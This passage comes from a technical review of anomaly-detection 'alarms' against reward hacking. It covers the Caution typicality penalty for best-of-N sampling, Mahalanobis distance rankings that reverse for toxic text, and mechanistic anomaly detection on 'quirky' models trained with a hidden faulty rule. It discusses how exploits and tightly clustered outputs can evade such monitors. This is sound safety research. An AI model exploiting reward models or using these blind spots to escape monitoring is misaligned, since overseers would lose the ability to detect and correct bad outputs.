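By contrast, an agent that learns only from a fixed set of past data can't try an unfamiliar action to find out what it is worth, so overestimates go uncorrected. *Pessimism* means acting on a deliberately low estimate, with a larger reduction where the data are sparse. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) covers both cases, adding a bonus when the agent can explore and subtracting the same bonus when it can't. Best-of-N sampling resembles the second case, because nobody checks the true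 quality of a high-scoring answer before the system returns it.

### The adjusted score

Caution replaces the random target with part of the reward model itself. Let $T(x,y)$ be the hidden state that the reward model computes at its tenth layer for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. A smaller network $P$ learns to reproduce $T$ on ordinary answers, which the researchers sample from the language model. The system then returns the candidate with the highest adjusted score,

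$$r_{\text{adj}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Both the score and the error are first rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 on a separate set of answers. Training the predictor takes at most 5,000 examples and no human labels, and checking an answer costs about as much as scoring it.

Suppose a system has three candidate answers. A is a wrong answer that exploits the reward model, B is a good answer in a slightly unusual style, and C is an ordinary answer of middling quality. A negative error means an answer is more typical than average.

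| Candidate | Score | Error | Adjusted, λ = 0.5 | Adjusted, λ = 1 | Adjusted, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 0.5 | −7.0 |
| B | 1.2 | −0.5 | 1.45 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| C | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.70 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the system still picks the exploit. It picks the good answer for any $\lambda$ between 0.6 and 2, and the most ordinary answer above that. If the penalty were always larger than the amount by which the reward model over-scores an answer, the adjusted score would be a lower bound on quality. The predictor's training doesn't ensure this, so the operator has to choose $\lambda$ by experiment.

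### Results with up to 512 samples

The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the main reward model was a small one from the OpenAssistant project (OASST). The researchers trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They tested it on new GSM8K problems, the harder MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed collection of reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy at the best N and at N = 512.

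| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best N | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Typicality alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

With the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K peaks higher and then falls by 1.5 points instead of about 8. On BIG-Bench Hard, it still falls by 7.5 points. Yu and colleagues describe the GSM8K accuracy as rising steadily with N, which doesn't quite fit the 1.5-point fall. They also report a 15.5% relative improvement, which compares accuracy at the penalty's best N with the reward model's final accuracy. At N = 512 for both, the gain is 9.6 percentage points, or 13% in relative terms.

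The penalty in these experiments was stronger than the formula suggests. The labels on Yu and colleagues' plots show a weighted average of typicality and reward, so their setting of 0.8 gives typicality four times the weight of the reward. This corresponds to $\lambda = 4$ in the formula, the value at which C wins in the three-candidate example. One passage of their appendix gives the setting as 0.2, but in their sweep that setting ended at 72.5% on GSM8K, which doesn't match the main results, so those must come from a setting near 0.8.

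### When typicality alone does better

On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, ignoring the reward model's score and returning the answer with the smallest prediction error worked best. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model becomes unreliable on problems harder than its training data, while the superficial features that distort its scores do not distort typicality. The collapse to 1.7% supports the first part of this explanation. At that point the highest-scoring answers were nearly always wrong, so giving the score even a fifth of the weight did harm.

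But this also means that typicality was a good way to choose answers in its own right, as well as a correction to the reward model. The reason may be that it favoured answers in the required format. The GSM8K prompt told the model to end with four hash signs and the final number. In Yu and colleagues' main example, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 answers to a question about laundry was long, wrong, and lacked this ending. Caution moved it down to 996th place. For another question, caution moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues also remark that on easier problems most answers contain the right result but some break the format, and that selecting by typicality at least filters those out.

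Some of the gain therefore probably comes from enforcing a format, which a one-line rule could also do. The researchers do not report a comparison with such a rule. The same problem may explain the extreme result on BIG-Bench Hard, where many questions are multiple-choice and guessing would score much higher than 1.7%.

The reference set here contained Llama's answers to GSM8K problems, not the preference data used to train the reward model. A low error on BIG-Bench Hard therefore means that an answer resembles Llama's usual solution to a school mathematics problem. The results are useful evidence for the second premise because they show that typicality in this sense can rank bad answers below good ones. They provide little evidence about whether the over-scored answers lay outside the reward model's training data.

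Choosing by typicality also gives up much of the benefit of best-of-N. If a model makes the same mistake in 90% of its attempts at a problem, the most typical answer will usually contain that mistake, whereas a good reward model could score one of the rare correct answers highest. Typicality works best when the typical answer is right, as it mostly is for this model on GSM8K.

### Which features to predict

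The researchers also ran the original form of random network distillation, which uses a randomly initialized target instead of the reward model's features. The table shows GSM8K accuracy at N = 512 for several weights on typicality.

| Weight on typicality | Reward-model features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 (typicality alone) | 79.8% | 72.9% |

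Random features recovered less than half as much accuracy, and they lowered the peak at every weight. An alarm therefore needs a representation that captures something relevant about the text. The experiment doesn't show that the representation has to come from the reward model, since the researchers did not try features from the language model itself or from an unrelated one. Using more layers of the reward model also helped, raising final accuracy on a subset of 100 problems from 77% with two layers to 84% with ten.

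More accurate predictors were not better at detecting unusual answers. Predictors with the reward model's own architecture had about half the error of the simplified ones, but final accuracy was lower, at 78.4% to 80.2% against 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the more accurate predictors also reproduced the features of unusual answers, so prediction error no longer set those answers apart. The differences are small, but they are consistent with a concern Burda and colleagues had already discussed, that a perfect copy of the target would have no error on any input.

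### What the theorem proves

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified setting. An answer is a vector $y$ of $d$ features, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The true reward is a weighted sum of features within a smaller subspace $V$. The learned reward is the true reward plus an error $w \cdot y_\perp$, where $y_\perp$ is the part of the answer outside $V$. The first premise holds by assumption, since the reward model makes no errors inside $V$.

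Suppose that the penalty is $\lambda\lVert y_\perp\rVert$ with $\lambda \ge \lVert w\rVert$. The error can never exceed $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert y_\perp\rVert$, so the adjusted score never exceeds the true reward. The truly best of the N answers loses $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\lVert y_\perp\rVert$ to the penalty on average, because being best depends only on features inside $V$. (This step needs the features inside and outside $V$ to be uncorrelated, which the paper does not state.) It follows that

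$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{best true reward} - \text{true reward of caution's choice}\big] \;\le\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\lVert y_\perp\rVert .$$

The right-hand side does not depend on N. Ordinary best-of-N loses a fixed fraction of the best true reward, which grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log N}$, so marking down atypical answers must give a higher true reward once N is large enough.

Caution may need a very large number of draws before its guarantee overtakes best-of-N. Suppose all features are independent with variance 1, and the error has the same variance as the true reward. Best-of-N then loses 29% of the best available reward. Caution's guarantee overtakes it at about 190 draws if there is only one direction outside $V$, but takes more than $10^{20}$ draws if there are nine. Caution may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't show that it does at realistic values of N. This setting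 also has no collapse to prevent, because the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality.

The second half of the proof shows that prediction error can approximate $\lVert y_\perp\rVert$, because a predictor trained only on examples inside $V$ never learns to match the target in other directions. The experiments differ from this setting in two ways. The theorem uses a random target, the version that did badly on GSM8K. In the experiments, the predictor also trained on the language model's own samples, which would extend outside $V$ in the theorem's setting. With enough of these samples, a linear predictor would learn the target in every direction and the penalty would vanish.

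### Limiting the whole sampling distribution

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies pessimism without measuring atypicality, by limiting how far selection can shift the distribution of answers. Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as before. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary samples is $\varepsilon$, the mean squared error on the selected answers is therefore at most $N\varepsilon^2$, and their average over-scoring is at most $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02, the bound on over-scoring is 0.1 at N = 25 and 0.45 at N = 512. The paper proves that in some cases the loss does grow at this rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

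Their alternative draws from

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\max\!\Big\{0,\ \frac{r(x,y)-m}{\beta}\Big\},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\beta$ controls the caution, and $m$ is set so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the best trade-off between average score and chi-squared divergence from $\pi_0$. An answer's probability rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds $m$, so a single extreme score has limited influence. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, no answer becomes more than 11 times as likely. An exploit that the model writes once in 1,000 draws would then appear at most 1.1% of the time, however many samples the system takes, while best-of-512 could return it 40% of the time.

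This protection covers flattery and other ordinary-looking errors as well as strange ones, because the guarantee depends only on the average size of the errors. However, it also limits excellent answers that are rare. Caution is meant to avoid this by penalizing only answers that look unusual, so it cannot catch an exploit that looks normal. In a GSM8K comparison, Yu and colleagues report that caution was more stable at large N, and that combining it with chi-squared sampling was about as stable as using caution alone.

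In Huang and colleagues' own GSM8K experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using a different OASST reward model to pick the best of 8,192 samples gave 4.4% lower accuracy, in relative terms, than drawing a single sample. Their pessimistic method gave 5.2% higher accuracy than a single draw. With the strongest of their four reward models, best-of-N improved on a single draw by 30.5% and their method by 29.7%. The better reward model therefore raised accuracy much more than pessimism did, and left little for pessimism to correct.

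Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue for adjusting the amount of pessimism to the distribution of scores. Their analysis supports pessimism when the tails are heavy and picking the top scorer when they are light. A simpler hedge is soft best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots and found only a modest benefit, because no single setting was best for every type of error.

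### Why 512 draws are a weak test of gaming

None of the experiments with caution tests the third premise, that an optimizer cannot remove the distance while keeping the unearned reward. Llama's weights stay fixed, so it writes the same answers with or without a penalty. Selection can pick an answer that exploits the reward model and also escapes the predictor's penalty only if Llama already happens to write one. Selection also shifts the outputs much less than reinforcement learning can, since reaching a KL divergence of 20 nats would take more than a billion samples per prompt.

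The candidates also come from the same model that produced the predictor's training data, and on GSM8K even the problems are of the same kind. The test therefore doesn't cover the regions where a policy might find text that the predictor copies well and the reward model over-scores. Even so, accuracy under selection by typicality alone fell by 0.9 to 1.7 points between the best N and N = 512, which is a slight sign of pressure on the typicality score.

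Training against a prediction-error penalty also raises problems that selection avoids. In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) found that random network distillation could distinguish unfamiliar actions well enough when learning from fixed data, contrary to earlier work. The problem was that the policy could not effectively reduce the penalty, and they solved it by changing how the network combined its inputs. A language-model policy could have the opposite problem if it learned to reduce the penalty without giving up the exploit.

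## Why distance can rank outputs in the wrong order

A distance alarm can fail even when no optimizer is working against it. The alarm relies on distance ranking bad outputs above acceptable ones, and some kinds of text reverse that order. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, found that a language model's activations can help distinguish hateful tweets from ordinary ones, but a distance computed from the same activations ranks the hateful tweets as more normal.

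### How a distant group gets small distances

Let $G$ be a group of texts whose representations have mean $\nu$ and covariance $C$, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the reference set. The group's average squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$\mathbb{E}_G\big[D^2\big] = \underbrace{(\nu-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu)}_{\text{displacement of the centre}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma^{-1}C\big)}_{\text{spread}}.$$

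The identity follows from writing $h-\mu$ as $(h-\nu)+(\nu-\mu)$ and expanding the square. The cross term averages to zero, so it holds for any distribution. For the reference set, the displacement is zero and the spread equals the number of coordinates $d$.

Suppose that a detector uses nine features, and that ordinary texts have an average squared distance of 9 from their centre. A group of bad texts is centred 1.5 standard deviations from that point, which adds 2.25 to their average squared distance. But they have only half the variance of ordinary texts in every direction, so their spread contributes 4.5 instead of 9. Their average squared distance is therefore 6.75, which makes them look more normal than the ordinary texts. If both groups are Gaussian, the detector's AUROC is 0.34. A classifier that used only the position along the line between the two centres would have an AUROC of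 0.89.

More dimensions make the problem worse, because the spread term grows with $d$ but the displacement does not have to. With 4,096 activations, a group with 10% less variance than the reference set could have its centre 20 standard deviations from the reference centre and still have a smaller average squared distance from it than the reference set does.

### Where distance failed and where it worked

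Saghir described each text by nine numbers computed from the activations of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, such as how much the activations change direction from one layer to the next. He fitted a Mahalanobis distance to a few hundred normal texts per task and tested it on other texts, comparing those of similar length. The table shows how much larger each term was for abnormal texts than for normal texts.

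| Abnormal texts | Difference in displacement | Difference in spread | AUROC of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chatbot conversations (ToxicChat) | +0.73 | −2.44 | 0.457 |
| Hateful tweets (HateSpeech) | +0.38 | −2.08 | 0.444 |
| Toxic news comments (Civil Comments) | +0.18 | −0.53 | 0.467 |
| Ironic tweets | +0.27 | −1.75 | 0.435 |
| Jailbreak prompts | +4.06 | −1.08 | 0.657 |
| Spam messages | +5.09 | +4.34 | 0.742 |

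The centre of the abnormal group was farther away in every case, but in the first four tasks the group's tighter spread outweighed that distance and reversed the ranking. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples with the same nine features reached 0.656 on ToxicChat and 0.644 on HateSpeech, so the features did contain useful information.

These reversals are small. The confidence intervals for ToxicChat and jailbreaks include 0.5, but the HateSpeech, Civil Comments and irony results are clearly below chance. Across five language models and four of the tasks, 19 of 20 results were on the same side of chance as the main model's, and the other was exactly at chance.

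Distance was clearly better than chance in five of ten further comparisons, including prompt injections (AUROC 0.711) and encyclopedia topics (0.792). The other five were inconclusive, with no significant reversals. A nearest-neighbour distance on averaged final-layer activations did better on changes of topic, with an AUROC of 0.904 for telling sports stories from world news. But it scored 0.302 on ToxicChat, which is worse than chance, so the reversals aren't specific to Mahalanobis distance or the nine features.

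Distance therefore worked best when the abnormal texts had a different subject or purpose, and worst when they differed in tone. Many reward-model exploits seem closer to a difference in tone, because a flattering or overconfident answer covers the same subject as a good answer to the same prompt. This is only an analogy, because Saghir tested texts given to a model, not outputs that a reward model had over-scored.

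### Why the ranking is hard to repair

Reversing the score would turn an AUROC of 0.444 into 0.556, but the operator would need labelled examples to know when to reverse it. A reversed score would also fail on spam, where the original ranking was right.

Saghir tested the role of spread by moving the abnormal points towards or away from their own centre until both groups had equal spread. This raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545 on HateSpeech and from 0.457 to 0.572 on ToxicChat. On spam, it lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636, because the abnormal texts' larger spread had been helping. On Civil Comments, the abnormal texts had the larger average squared distance after the adjustment, but the AUROC was still only 0.488. A few very distant texts can raise a group's average without changing most of the pairwise comparisons that determine AUROC. The adjustment requires labels, so it can't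 serve as a correction in practice.

A two-sided rule, which also flags outputs unusually close to the reference mean, did not solve the problem when Saghir tried a version of it. That version estimated how common each distance was among ordinary texts and flagged the uncommon ones. The AUROC on Civil Comments rose from 0.468 to 0.502, which is no better than guessing, while it fell from 0.748 to 0.666 on jailbreaks and from 0.831 to 0.691 on spam.

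Using the language model's own likelihoods instead of a distance can produce the wrong order on other tasks. In one comparison, average negative log-likelihood ranked toxic conversations somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.591. It ranked spam in the wrong order, with an AUROC of 0.298, because spam was more predictable to the language model than ordinary messages were. Nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.925 on spam.

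### What a more uniform policy might do to the alarm

No optimizer produced the texts in these experiments, but the same arithmetic would apply to a policy that settles on one style of answer because the reward model scores it highly. Such a policy's outputs might move away from the reference mean and also become more alike. If their variance halved in all 4,096 directions, their mean would have to move more than 45 standard deviations before their average squared distance exceeded that of ordinary outputs. This is an inference from the formula, and real policies would keep some variety because they answer different prompts.

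In the InfoRM experiments, by contrast, hacked outputs had much larger Mahalanobis distances than normal ones, so any loss of variety did not cancel their displacement. The number of coordinates may be part of the reason. With InfoRM's 128 coordinates, a displacement of eight standard deviations is enough to offset a halving of the variance.

Someone monitoring a training run can avoid this cancellation by calculating the two terms separately for each batch of outputs. A sudden drop in spread would then be a warning even if the average distance stayed the same. This method requires no labelled examples, but it can't identify which outputs are bad. The spread may also drop for harmless reasons, such as the policy learning a required format.

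*Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports that unfamiliar images also concentrate near a single point in a trained network's feature space. The paper's detector treats images close to that point as abnormal, so tight grouping helps detection. An operator could use this method to detect an exploit only after finding where the exploit's outputs gather.

### Length can create or hide a signal

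A distance score may also fail to measure what its operator intends because texts differ in length. Saghir adapted one of the scores he tested from a method for judging generated answers. It combines the variation among a text's token representations with their drift between layers. The score mostly detected that abnormal texts were longer. Its AUROC on spam was 0.919, but it fell to 0.530 when he grouped the messages by length and compared equal numbers of spam and normal messages within each group. The same procedure lowered its AUROC on jailbreaks from 0.836 to 0.455.

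Matching on length sometimes improves a detector's results. Saghir's own distance score rose from 0.828 to 0.848 on spam, and another score rose from 0.528 to 0.805. Matching also changes which texts the test covers. For the distance score, only 30% of the spam data remained, so the result is weak evidence about very long or very short messages.

Reward models tend to favour long answers, so an alarm that appears to catch hacked answers might only be catching long ones. It would then flag good long answers and miss short exploits, such as the confident errors that Lamparth and colleagues' chatbot produced under a length penalty. A fair test would compare hacked and acceptable answers of similar length.

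Length can also reduce distance when the detector averages token representations. If the tokens were independent, making an answer four times as long would cut the variance of its average to a quarter. With 4,096 activations, the spread term would fall from 4,096 to 1,024, and the centre would have to move 55 standard deviations to offset that. The effect should be smaller in real text, where tokens are related, but a policy that exploited a reward model's preference for length could still look more normal as its answers grew.

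### What averaging loses

Averaging can also discard the information that distinguishes bad text. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, a broad collection of text. They treated the Pile as normal and five other sources as abnormal. Mahalanobis distance on averaged token representations had an AUROC of 97.9% on Twitter posts but only 35.3% on posts from the forum 4chan, so it usually ranked the 4chan posts as more normal than text from the Pile. Nearest-neighbour distance reached 39.3% on 4chan. AP-OOD, their method that learns which tokens to emphasize, reached 88.0%.

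At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary texts, AP-OOD still missed 88% of the 4chan posts, and Mahalanobis distance missed 93%. AP-OOD ranked most 4chan posts above most ordinary texts, but many ordinary texts were among those with the most extreme scores. An alarm flags only the most extreme scores, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm.

AP-OOD also learns the directions in which it measures distance, so the 4chan comparison does not prove that averaging caused the reversal. Hofmann and colleagues isolated the effect of averaging better in a test on a summarization model, where they gave all tokens equal weight within AP-OOD and kept the number of learned directions the same. On the model's outputs, the average AUROC fell from 95.6% to 84.7%, and the share of abnormal texts missed rose from 17% to 60%. Averaging made detection much worse in this test, but it did not reverse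 the ranking on average.

### Images that looked more likely than the training data

The image model that rated photographs of house numbers as more likely than its own training photographs is an older example of such a reversal. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalizing flow on a collection of photographs called CIFAR-10. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and photographs of house numbers averaged 2.39, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the average gap was about 3,300 bits per image.

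The reversal appeared in two other kinds of generative model, and averaging the likelihoods of five flows did not remove it. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation was that house numbers "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution, with roughly the same mean and less variance. This is closely related to the centre-and-spread formula. Under a Gaussian density, if two groups have the same mean, their average negative log densities differ only by half the difference in their spread. Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate version of this result for flows. They also showed that turning an image greyer, which reduces the variance of its pixels, could raise its likelihood. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

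Bland, repetitive text might be like a flat image, since each part is easy to predict from the rest. If so, a likelihood-based alarm could fail to flag some of the best-known results of reward hacking.

Later work refined the explanation. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) describes evidence that the likelihood a model assigns to an image is strongly correlated with how well simple software can compress the image. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) attributes the reversal to simpler data lying on a surface with fewer dimensions. A model can assign such data a very high density and still almost never generate it, because the surface has so little volume. To correct for this, the paper estimates the surface's number of dimensions as well as the likelihood.

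*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) restores the expected order by disturbing each image before the flow scores it, with larger disturbances for images less similar to a stored set of ordinary ones. The correction works even if the flow receives only meaningless noise instead of the image. This suggests that much of the detection comes from the comparison with stored images, and that the information the flow gets from the image may contribute little.

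### Any ranking is possible in some coordinates

Better density estimates would not remove every reversal, because density depends on the coordinates, as the earlier example of $z$ and $e^z$ showed. If an invertible function $f$ maps $x$ to $z$, then in one dimension

$$p_Z\big(f(x)\big) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

The density falls where $f$ stretches the space and rises where $f$ compresses it.

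Suppose a quantity $x$ between 0 and 1 has density $2x$, so small values are rare. We could equally well record $x^2$ or $x^4$, since each can be recovered from the others. The table compares an output with $x = 0.1$ and one with $x = 0.95$.

| Recorded quantity | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.95 | Mahalanobis distance at x = 0.1 | Mahalanobis distance at x = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.40 | 1.20 |
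| $x^2$ | 1 | 1 | 1.70 | 1.39 |
| $x^4$ | 50 | 0.55 | 1.12 | 1.61 |

In the first row, the output with $x = 0.1$ looks more abnormal by either measure. In the second, the two outputs have the same density. In the third, the other output looks more abnormal by both measures, although neither output has changed.

In *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking. For a desired score $s(x)$ that is continuous and stays above some positive number, they define the new coordinate

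$$z(x) = \int_0^x \frac{p_X(t)}{s(t)}\,dt.$$

The derivative of the new coordinate with respect to $x$ is $p_X(x)/s(x)$, so the density in the new coordinate is $s(x)$. With many coordinates, changing one in this way is enough.

They also give an example that needs no change of coordinates. In a set of pixels, about one in 1,000 is pure white and the rest are black or almost black. The dark colours fill a region 1,000 times as large as the white ones, so the two regions have about the same density. A density threshold would not flag the white pixels, even though they are rare and obvious to the eye. Exploits that are rare in the reference set but nearly identical to each other could escape a density alarm for the same reason.

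The theorem shows that the success of a density-based detector depends on the representation. It doesn't show that density will fail on any particular reward model, because a neural network's layers are not designed to mislead a detector. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) found that the accuracy of Mahalanobis detectors varied strongly between image models and between ways of normalizing their features. The paper also gives a rule for choosing the normalization from ordinary data alone. This rule beat fixed choices in most settings, so the representation can be improved without abnormal examples.

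The operator can avoid the coordinate problem by dividing the density by a second density that describes the expected anomalies. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. But the operator must then guess what the anomalies will look like. Using general web text as the background for the relative Mahalanobis distance is one such guess.

Le Lan and Dinh's argument applies to continuous data, while text is discrete. Relabelling sentences does not change their probabilities, but choosing which sentences to count as the same does. Researchers also disagree about how much the choice of coordinates explains the failures in practice. Some, whose work Le Lan and Dinh discuss, assume that normal and abnormal images never overlap and attribute the failures to errors in the estimated densities instead.

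### Outputs that share a representation

Some errors cannot be detected with any distance score because the representation does not encode them. If a reward model computes its reward from the last token's vector, two answers with the same vector get the same reward and the same distance, even if one answer is worse. Different texts rarely have exactly the same vector, but their vectors can be close enough that ordinary variation hides the difference.

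In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to detect images of dogs using the features of a classifier trained to recognize aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, where chance is 0.5. The classifier's training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped. A reward model may likewise have learned to recognize a confident explanation without learning to check whether it is true.

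The researchers trained a linear classifier on labelled features from normal and abnormal images to estimate the best that any detector could do. Even this classifier could not clearly separate the harder cases. They call the remaining error irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, and an operator can also look at other layers.

When the features did differ between normal and abnormal images, keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required abnormal images, and the best choice for one kind of abnormal image made other kinds harder to detect. A developer who tunes an alarm on known exploits could therefore weaken it against new ones.

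*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that distance methods easily detect abnormal images that are very different from the training data but do worse on those that resemble it. An exploit that differs from a good answer only in being incorrect would also be harder to detect.

Shared representations also affect estimates of how far a whole policy has moved. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy and $\pi$ the optimized one. For all the outputs $y$ that share a representation,

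$$\frac{\Big(\sum_y \big(\pi(y)-\pi_0(y)\big)\Big)^2}{\sum_y \pi_0(y)} \;\le\; \sum_y \frac{\big(\pi(y)-\pi_0(y)\big)^2}{\pi_0(y)},$$

by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The left side is these outputs' contribution to the chi-squared divergence between representations, and the right side is their contribution to the divergence between outputs. Merging outputs can only reduce the measured divergence. Hofmann and colleagues use a related fact about single texts: a representation is at least as probable as any text that produces it. A rare representation therefore implies a rare text, but a rare text can have a common representation.

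Suppose that a correct proof and a flawed one have the same representation, and that the starting policy writes the correct proof 80% of the time and the flawed one 20% of the time. If training reverses these shares, the chi-squared divergence between the starting and trained policies is 2.25 when measured on outputs but zero when measured on representations. The reversal doesn't change the average score from the reward model, so it could happen for some other reason, for example if the flawed proof is easier to write.

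An operator therefore can't replace the divergence in Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared bound with one measured on representations and keep the guarantee. The replacement would be valid if the true reward depended only on the representation, but then no two outputs with the same representation could differ in quality. A penalty computed from the policy's output probabilities, such as the usual KL penalty, does reflect the change.

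## Anomaly detection on language-model activations

An alarm can also measure distance in the activations of the language model that writes an output, instead of those of the reward model that scores it. If the language model reaches an answer by a trick, its activations may show this even when the text looks fine. But Saghir's reversed rankings came from such activations, so the trick won't necessarily produce a larger distance. Researchers have fitted detectors only to normal examples and tested them on planted errors, hidden triggers and harmful text. These tests are relevant to reward hacking only by analogy, because their anomalies did not come from optimizing against a reward model.

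### Ordinary outputs produced for unusual reasons

In 2022, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center proposed *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which flags an output if the model produced it by a different internal process than usual. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that can give a picture the same label, "airplane", either because it recognized the wings or because it reacted to a checkerboard pattern that an attacker taught it to associate with airplanes.

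The proposal grew out of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows when its output can't be trusted. A full solution would extract the correct answer from the activations. Anomaly detection is easier because it only requires detecting that the model isn't answering in its usual way. People can then discard the output or investigate it.

The operator needs a *trusted set* of examples on which the model behaves normally. This is stricter than requiring a reference set of approved outputs, because a model can give a good answer for a bad reason.

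### Models with two ways of answering

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models with a known anomaly. They wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions and fine-tuned eight language models on each, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The training answer was correct if the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a faulty rule if it contained Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 12 + 14 = 36. In the sentiment task, his rule labels a review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words, and this often gives the correct answer.

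The trusted set contained only Alice's easiest questions. The detector then had to separate Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest ones, as it would if people could check a model's work only on easy problems. At every layer, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe to predict the correct answer. They fitted a Gaussian to the probes' outputs on the trusted set and used Mahalanobis distance as the score, so each question was represented by one number per layer instead of thousands of activations. The method needed correct answers to Alice's questions but no examples of Bob.

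Standard logistic-regression probes achieved an average AUROC of 0.94. Their AUROC was above 0.99 on seven of the eleven tasks, and lowest on the three where the models had not learned to behave very differently for the two names.

These results were flawed because the trusted prompts all contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was missing. In their follow-up, Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. They used four Alice-like names in the trusted set and twelve different names of each kind in the test, so an unfamiliar name was no longer a clue. On Mistral 7B, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance improved on only one task and fell a lot on many.

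### Detection by method and by task

Johnston and colleagues compared many detectors on Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. Some used activations directly. Others used *attribution*, an estimate of how much replacing an attention head's activations with their average would change the model's preference for "yes" over "no". A third kind estimated how much such changes could damage a probe that predicts the model's answers. The table gives average AUROCs across tasks.

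| What the detector uses | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Damage to a probe | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Activations, plus unlabelled test data | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

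The last method looks for directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data do. It works better, but it needs a batch of test data that already contains anomalies, so it is more useful for gradual improvement than for catching the first anomaly.

Results varied much more between tasks than between methods. The next table covers the detectors that used only trusted data, with each detector's scores combined across layers.

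| Task | Average detector, Mistral | Average detector, Llama | Best detector, Mistral | Best detector, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City population | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
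| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Logical implication | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

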